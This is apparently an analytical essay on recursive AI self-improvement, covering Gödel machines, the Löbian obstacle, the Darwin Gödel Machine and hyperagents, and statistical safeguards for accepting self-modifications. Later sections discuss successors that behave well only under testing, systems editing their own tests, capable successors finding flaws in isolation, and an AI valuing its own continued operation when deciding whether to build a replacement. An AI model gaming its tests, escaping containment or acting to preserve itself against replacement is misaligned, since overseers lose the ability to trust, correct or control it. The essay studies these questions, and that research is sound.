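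Being unable to predict which designs will work also slows a search less than people might expect. Suppose one new design in 1,000 cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which one. A laboratory that tests 100 designs a year has about a 10% chance of finding one that year. If agents let it test 10,000 a year, it will almost certainly find several. The laboratory still can't predict which designs will succeed, but it is unlikely to wait long for one that does.

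Uncertainty can help progress, because researchers keep the successes and discard the failures. If 100 designs are on average no better than the current one, and their true quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 2.5 points better than the current design, or about five points better if the standard deviation is two. A theory that could identify the best design in advance would save 99 tests but would not increase the gain.

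No laboratory could afford to run the 10,000 tests at full scale, but with small tests it might discard the one design that matters. The search also has to measure quality accurately, or it will select lucky runs instead of good designs, as Epoch AI's test showed. Compute therefore still limits automated trials, and how severely depends on what small tests can reveal.

Progress that relies on experiments would also tend to be uneven. The transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and nobody calculated in advance what it would do. If another design that important exists, premise 1 implies that it too could arrive without much warning, so reliance on experiments probably doesn't guarantee smooth, gradual progress.

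### Forecasts and what they assume

Some recent forecasts extrapolate from the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report in a similar way, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck covers only the next year, and even within that year, compounding could increase labour far beyond anything in the data. With 10,000 times the labour, the speed-up would be 15-fold if σ is 0.83 and 100-fold if σ is 1.

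In November, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The new forecast relied on a comparison with mathematics, where AI had advanced faster than Patel expected. The comparison supports the claim that AI can supply very good research labour. It is less informative about the compute that research needs, because a proof can be checked in minutes on an ordinary computer, while testing a new architecture may take weeks on thousands of chips.

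In the November debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation and thinks a software-only explosion is unlikely. A ceiling on what labour can do without more compute would support this view of a software-only explosion, but it would not rule out rapid progress, because the supply of chips is growing too. In every formula above, doubling both compute and labour doubles output, so a laboratory can raise the ceiling by buying more chips.

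## Predicting systems that modify themselves

Premise 4 of the sceptics' argument is that when a system redesigns itself, neither it nor we can foresee the result. If an AI model designs and trains its own replacement, people might want to know how capable the replacement will be, whether it will pursue the same goals, and whether the original model can predict either. Capability may be predictable when goals are not, or the reverse. A chess program might predict with certainty that its replacement will also try to win, but not how well it will play. A laboratory might accurately forecast a replacement's exam scores without knowing anything about its goals.

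### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. One part of the program acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

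expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the present code

If the program keeps its present code, it continues searching, so the right-hand side includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense.

The program only has to prove which side is larger, without calculating either. If a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of the proof search for years, the program may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without predicting what the faster search will find. Such a proof establishes much less than a forecast of the program's abilities would. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between proving an improvement and proving that an agent can do a task beyond its present resources.

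The machine's goals have some protection, because it can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement under the old one. But a rewrite that increases utility may also reduce the machine's abilities. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment rewards repeating one action forever, so the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove, which for learned systems probably means nearly all of them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI programmer. The tool may help one model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained. Proving that it helps would require axioms about what billions of weights do and what tasks people will set, and nobody can write those down. The lack of such axioms also prevents theorists from calculating a new architecture's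 abilities.

A Gödel machine can handle uncertainty because its axioms can include probabilities. Schmidhuber also let the machine add its own observations to a proof, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. So the machine could use experiments, but it would still have to prove that good test results lead to higher utility later.

### Trusting a successor with the same axioms

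Even an agent that reasons perfectly has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose an agent reasons from a set of axioms T and wants to build a successor that acts only after proving from T that the action is safe. Before approving this design, the agent wants to prove that everything the successor proves is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents an agent that reasons from consistent axioms T from proving that everything its successor proves from T is true. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. If the agent could prove the quoted sentence for every statement, it could do so for 0 = 1, and T would then prove that 0 = 1. So the agent can vouch for its successor's proof of S only if T proves S anyway. It would have to check each of the successor's conclusions itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

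A Gödel machine faces what LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls the Löbian obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depends on the new version's proofs being correct. Agents "tile" if each builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, like identical tiles covering a floor.

One workaround is to give the agent an extra axiom stating that proofs from T are reliable. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can trust only one that uses a weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, can support ten generations of successors.

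Another approach was to build this kind of self-reference into HOL, a proof-checking program, and study it there. A 2016 document published by Open Philanthropy, which funded some of this research, described the work as "slow going".

The obstacle may disappear if agents rely on probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that later self. In the simplest case studied, the agent chooses a single plan covering every situation. If results depend only on outward behaviour, then for every plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself.

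Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent with a complete plan has already made all its successor's decisions. Realistic agents decide as they go, and even identical agents can then have trouble coordinating. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. The best plan is to press green both times, but if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff.

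To prove that this second kind of agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that such problems never arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then try to replace it with more realistic ones. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggested avoiding the obstacle by leaving part of the learning algorithm fixed. The rest of the AI could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to argue that the AI would end up with desirable properties.

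The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but it does not prevent anyone from building self-improving AI. An agent can adopt a successor without a proof, just as people rely on colleagues whose reasoning they have never verified.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation fails once minds greater than our own exist.

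Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* accepts part of this. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not predict all its moves. But they knew it would try to win and could reasonably expect it to beat most people.

Arbital uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to show that these are different kinds of knowledge. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you should expect Deep Blue to do much better. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

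We may be able to predict some of the results of what a more capable successor does, even if we can't foresee its actions. The same applies to an AI that designs a successor. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that the designer must approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. Very simple settings such as noughts and crosses are exceptions, because we already know the best moves and a cleverer player could not surprise us.

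This argument is a good reply to the claim that we can know nothing about a smarter system, but it is less reassuring about trained models. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rule it used to choose moves, and the rules of chess define winning. Developers don't write a language model's goals into its weights, and there is no agreed list of what a much better model should be able to do.

Past results can partly make up for not understanding how a system thinks. In the usual chess rating system, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, however either of them thinks. But these ratings are calculated from games already played, so a new successor has no rating on which to base a prediction.

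An AI system that can inspect itself still has difficulty predicting what its successor will be able to do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its models must fit inside that world. A conveniently small model of the successor would have to leave things out. The system could avoid this by running the successor in full, but it would then be testing the successor rather than predicting its capabilities.

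### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, an agent reads records of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

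The next round can start from any version in the archive, though versions with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be selected. A version that scores poorly can therefore still lead to a better one. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software, two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their own parents.

Testing every version thoroughly would be expensive, so on SWE-bench each version first attempted 10 tasks. Versions that passed attempted 50 more, and only the most promising attempted 200 in total. Even so, one run of 80 rewrites took about two weeks.

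Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, later extended the system. In the original, a fixed procedure written by people told each agent what to improve, but hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. These are the results of both systems on coding, in percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | System | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 50.0 |
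| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | Hyperagents | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Hyperagents | 8.4 | 26.7 |

The language model was frozen throughout, so every gain came from changes to the code around it. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Such changes can also help a newer model than the one they were made for. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from the SWE-bench run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

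Whether a system gets better at improving itself is harder to establish. When the original agent did all the rewriting, gains came early and then tapered off, which suggests that the rewritten agents were also better at rewriting. But the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that these two abilities often do not match, so they judge a version by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that paper's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do what a Gödel machine does. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from descendants it has already tested, because the true value also depends on descendants that do not exist yet.

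The assumption is even less plausible outside coding. When the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero. It reached 59% with instructions that people had adapted to the task, and hyperagents reached 71% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so measuring from that score exaggerates the progress.

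After practising on paper review and robotics, hyperagents were much better at producing agents that grade mathematics, a task the hyperagents had not seen before. This is the best evidence here that a system can learn to improve agents in general. Still, Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

The history of programs meant to improve themselves is a reason for caution. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviewed half a century of them, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which worked well at first and then stalled. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagreed, mainly because science as a whole keeps learning even though each scientist has limits, but expected that it might take a whole community of AI researchers to keep learning in the same way.

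Other successors search differently. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one that combines changes from different branches of the archive and another that evolves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

None of these systems designed a new architecture for its own model. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a later version might rewrite its training script, but they left that out because training is so expensive. Some other systems do update their own weights, using data they generate. The agents that search for architectures do train new designs, but GPT-6 Astra itself did not change after it helped to find Context-First DeltaNet. So far there is little direct evidence about premise 4 in the case that matters most to forecasters,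 where a system replaces itself with a model of a new design.

### The luck of the best score

A system that selects by test will tend to select lucky versions. Suppose 80 rewrites have no effect at all, and each version has a 50% chance of solving any task. On 200 tasks, the standard error of a version's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the best version will appear to solve 58 or 59% of tasks. With only 50 tasks each, the best would appear to be 17 points better than it is.

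The effect is smaller when results are less random. If each version solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the best of 80 versions scores only about 5 points too high by luck. In either case, luck cannot explain a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. It may well explain part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on Polyglot. There, the best agent scored 7 points lower on the full set than on the selection tasks, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. The rewrites may also have suited the 50 selection tasks better than the full set.

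Selection errors can also make a system worse. Suppose a system adopts any rewrite that scores higher than its parent when each attempts 200 tasks, under the same coin-flip conditions. A rewrite that lowers the true success rate by 3 points still has about a 27% chance of being adopted. If most proposals are slightly harmful, a long series of apparent improvements could leave the system less capable than when it started.

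### Fresh tests and an error budget

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that were not used to select it. In the example with 80 useless rewrites, the winner's score on new tasks would return to 50% on average. If the system then uses the new score to choose among several finalists, that score becomes biased too.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turn this into a rule for systems that make many changes. The system selects a candidate, freezes it and compares it with the current version on fresh data. To limit the total risk over its lifetime to δ, it allows the k-th of these tests an error probability of

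α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first test can have at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a change that is not an improvement, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most 5%.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small problem with known answers, choosing settings for a program that calculates areas under curves. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 proposals under each rule:

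| Rule for accepting a change | Trials with at least one false improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick tests | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick tests, then fresh tests at a fixed 5% error level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick tests, then fresh tests with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Fresh tests removed the errors, but the quick tests alone produced almost the same final performance with about a ninth of the resources. In this case, rejecting every change would have been by far the worst policy. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, even the quick tests made no errors.

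Smaller improvements take far more evidence to confirm. For an error level of 2.5% and an 80% chance of accepting a real improvement, one formula gives about 2,000 comparisons for a 10-point gain and 51,000 for a 2-point gain. More efficient tests need fewer comparisons, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the number. Because the error budget makes each test stricter than the last, a system that can gather only a limited amount of evidence per test will eventually stop accepting changes.

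The guarantee also requires that the system cannot edit the tests, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. Otherwise, it could raise its score by making the tests easier. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, but only after a proof.

### Limiting what a successor can do

Tests give better information about average performance than about goals. A successor that shares the original's goals and one that only behaves well during tests might get the same score. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a successor shows no harmful behaviour in 300 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

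Developers can rely less on prediction by limiting what a successor can do. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept a traceable record of every change. A program with no connection to the outside world cannot send an email, however capable it is. The developers need to know that the isolation works, which is usually easier than knowing what the program would do without it. But a more capable successor is more likely to find a flaw in the isolation, so the developers still need some idea of how capable it might be.

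They can also make changes in stages, for example by altering one component at a time or giving a new version minor tasks before important ones. This works best if behaviour changes gradually. Even a small change could be risky if an ability appears suddenly, and restoring the old version does not undo what the new one has done.

### Whether an AI would hold back

An AI system that cannot predict its successor's goals may have a reason not to build it. Suppose the system values its own continued operation at 1, a successor with the same goals at G, and a successor with different goals at zero. If p is the probability that the goals survive, building the successor is worthwhile when

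p·G > 1

At p = 0.9, the successor only has to be worth 11% more than the original to justify a single replacement, but the risk accumulates over many. If each replacement preserves the system's goals with probability 0.9, the chance that they survive 50 replacements is about 0.5%. That chance rises to 61% at 0.99 and 95% at 0.999. A system that cared about the distant future and expected many replacements would therefore have good reason to wait for better methods.

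Uncertainty about a successor's ability is a much weaker reason to hold back. If the system can test the successor safely and keep the old version, it can discard a successor that performs poorly and lose only the time and resources used in the attempt.

The argument also depends on the system having lasting goals, caring whether its successor shares them and being free to refuse. Current models may not meet all these conditions, and developers usually decide what to train next. Even a system that met them might create a successor if it expected a rival to replace it otherwise. It might also prefer changes like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which don't alter the weights and so probably pose less risk to its goals.

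Demski and colleagues treat people's trust in AI as another case of the same problem, because we must also decide whether to build systems whose actions we cannot predict. We keep building new models even though we are uncertain what their goals will be, so it would be unwise to count on an AI system to be more cautious.
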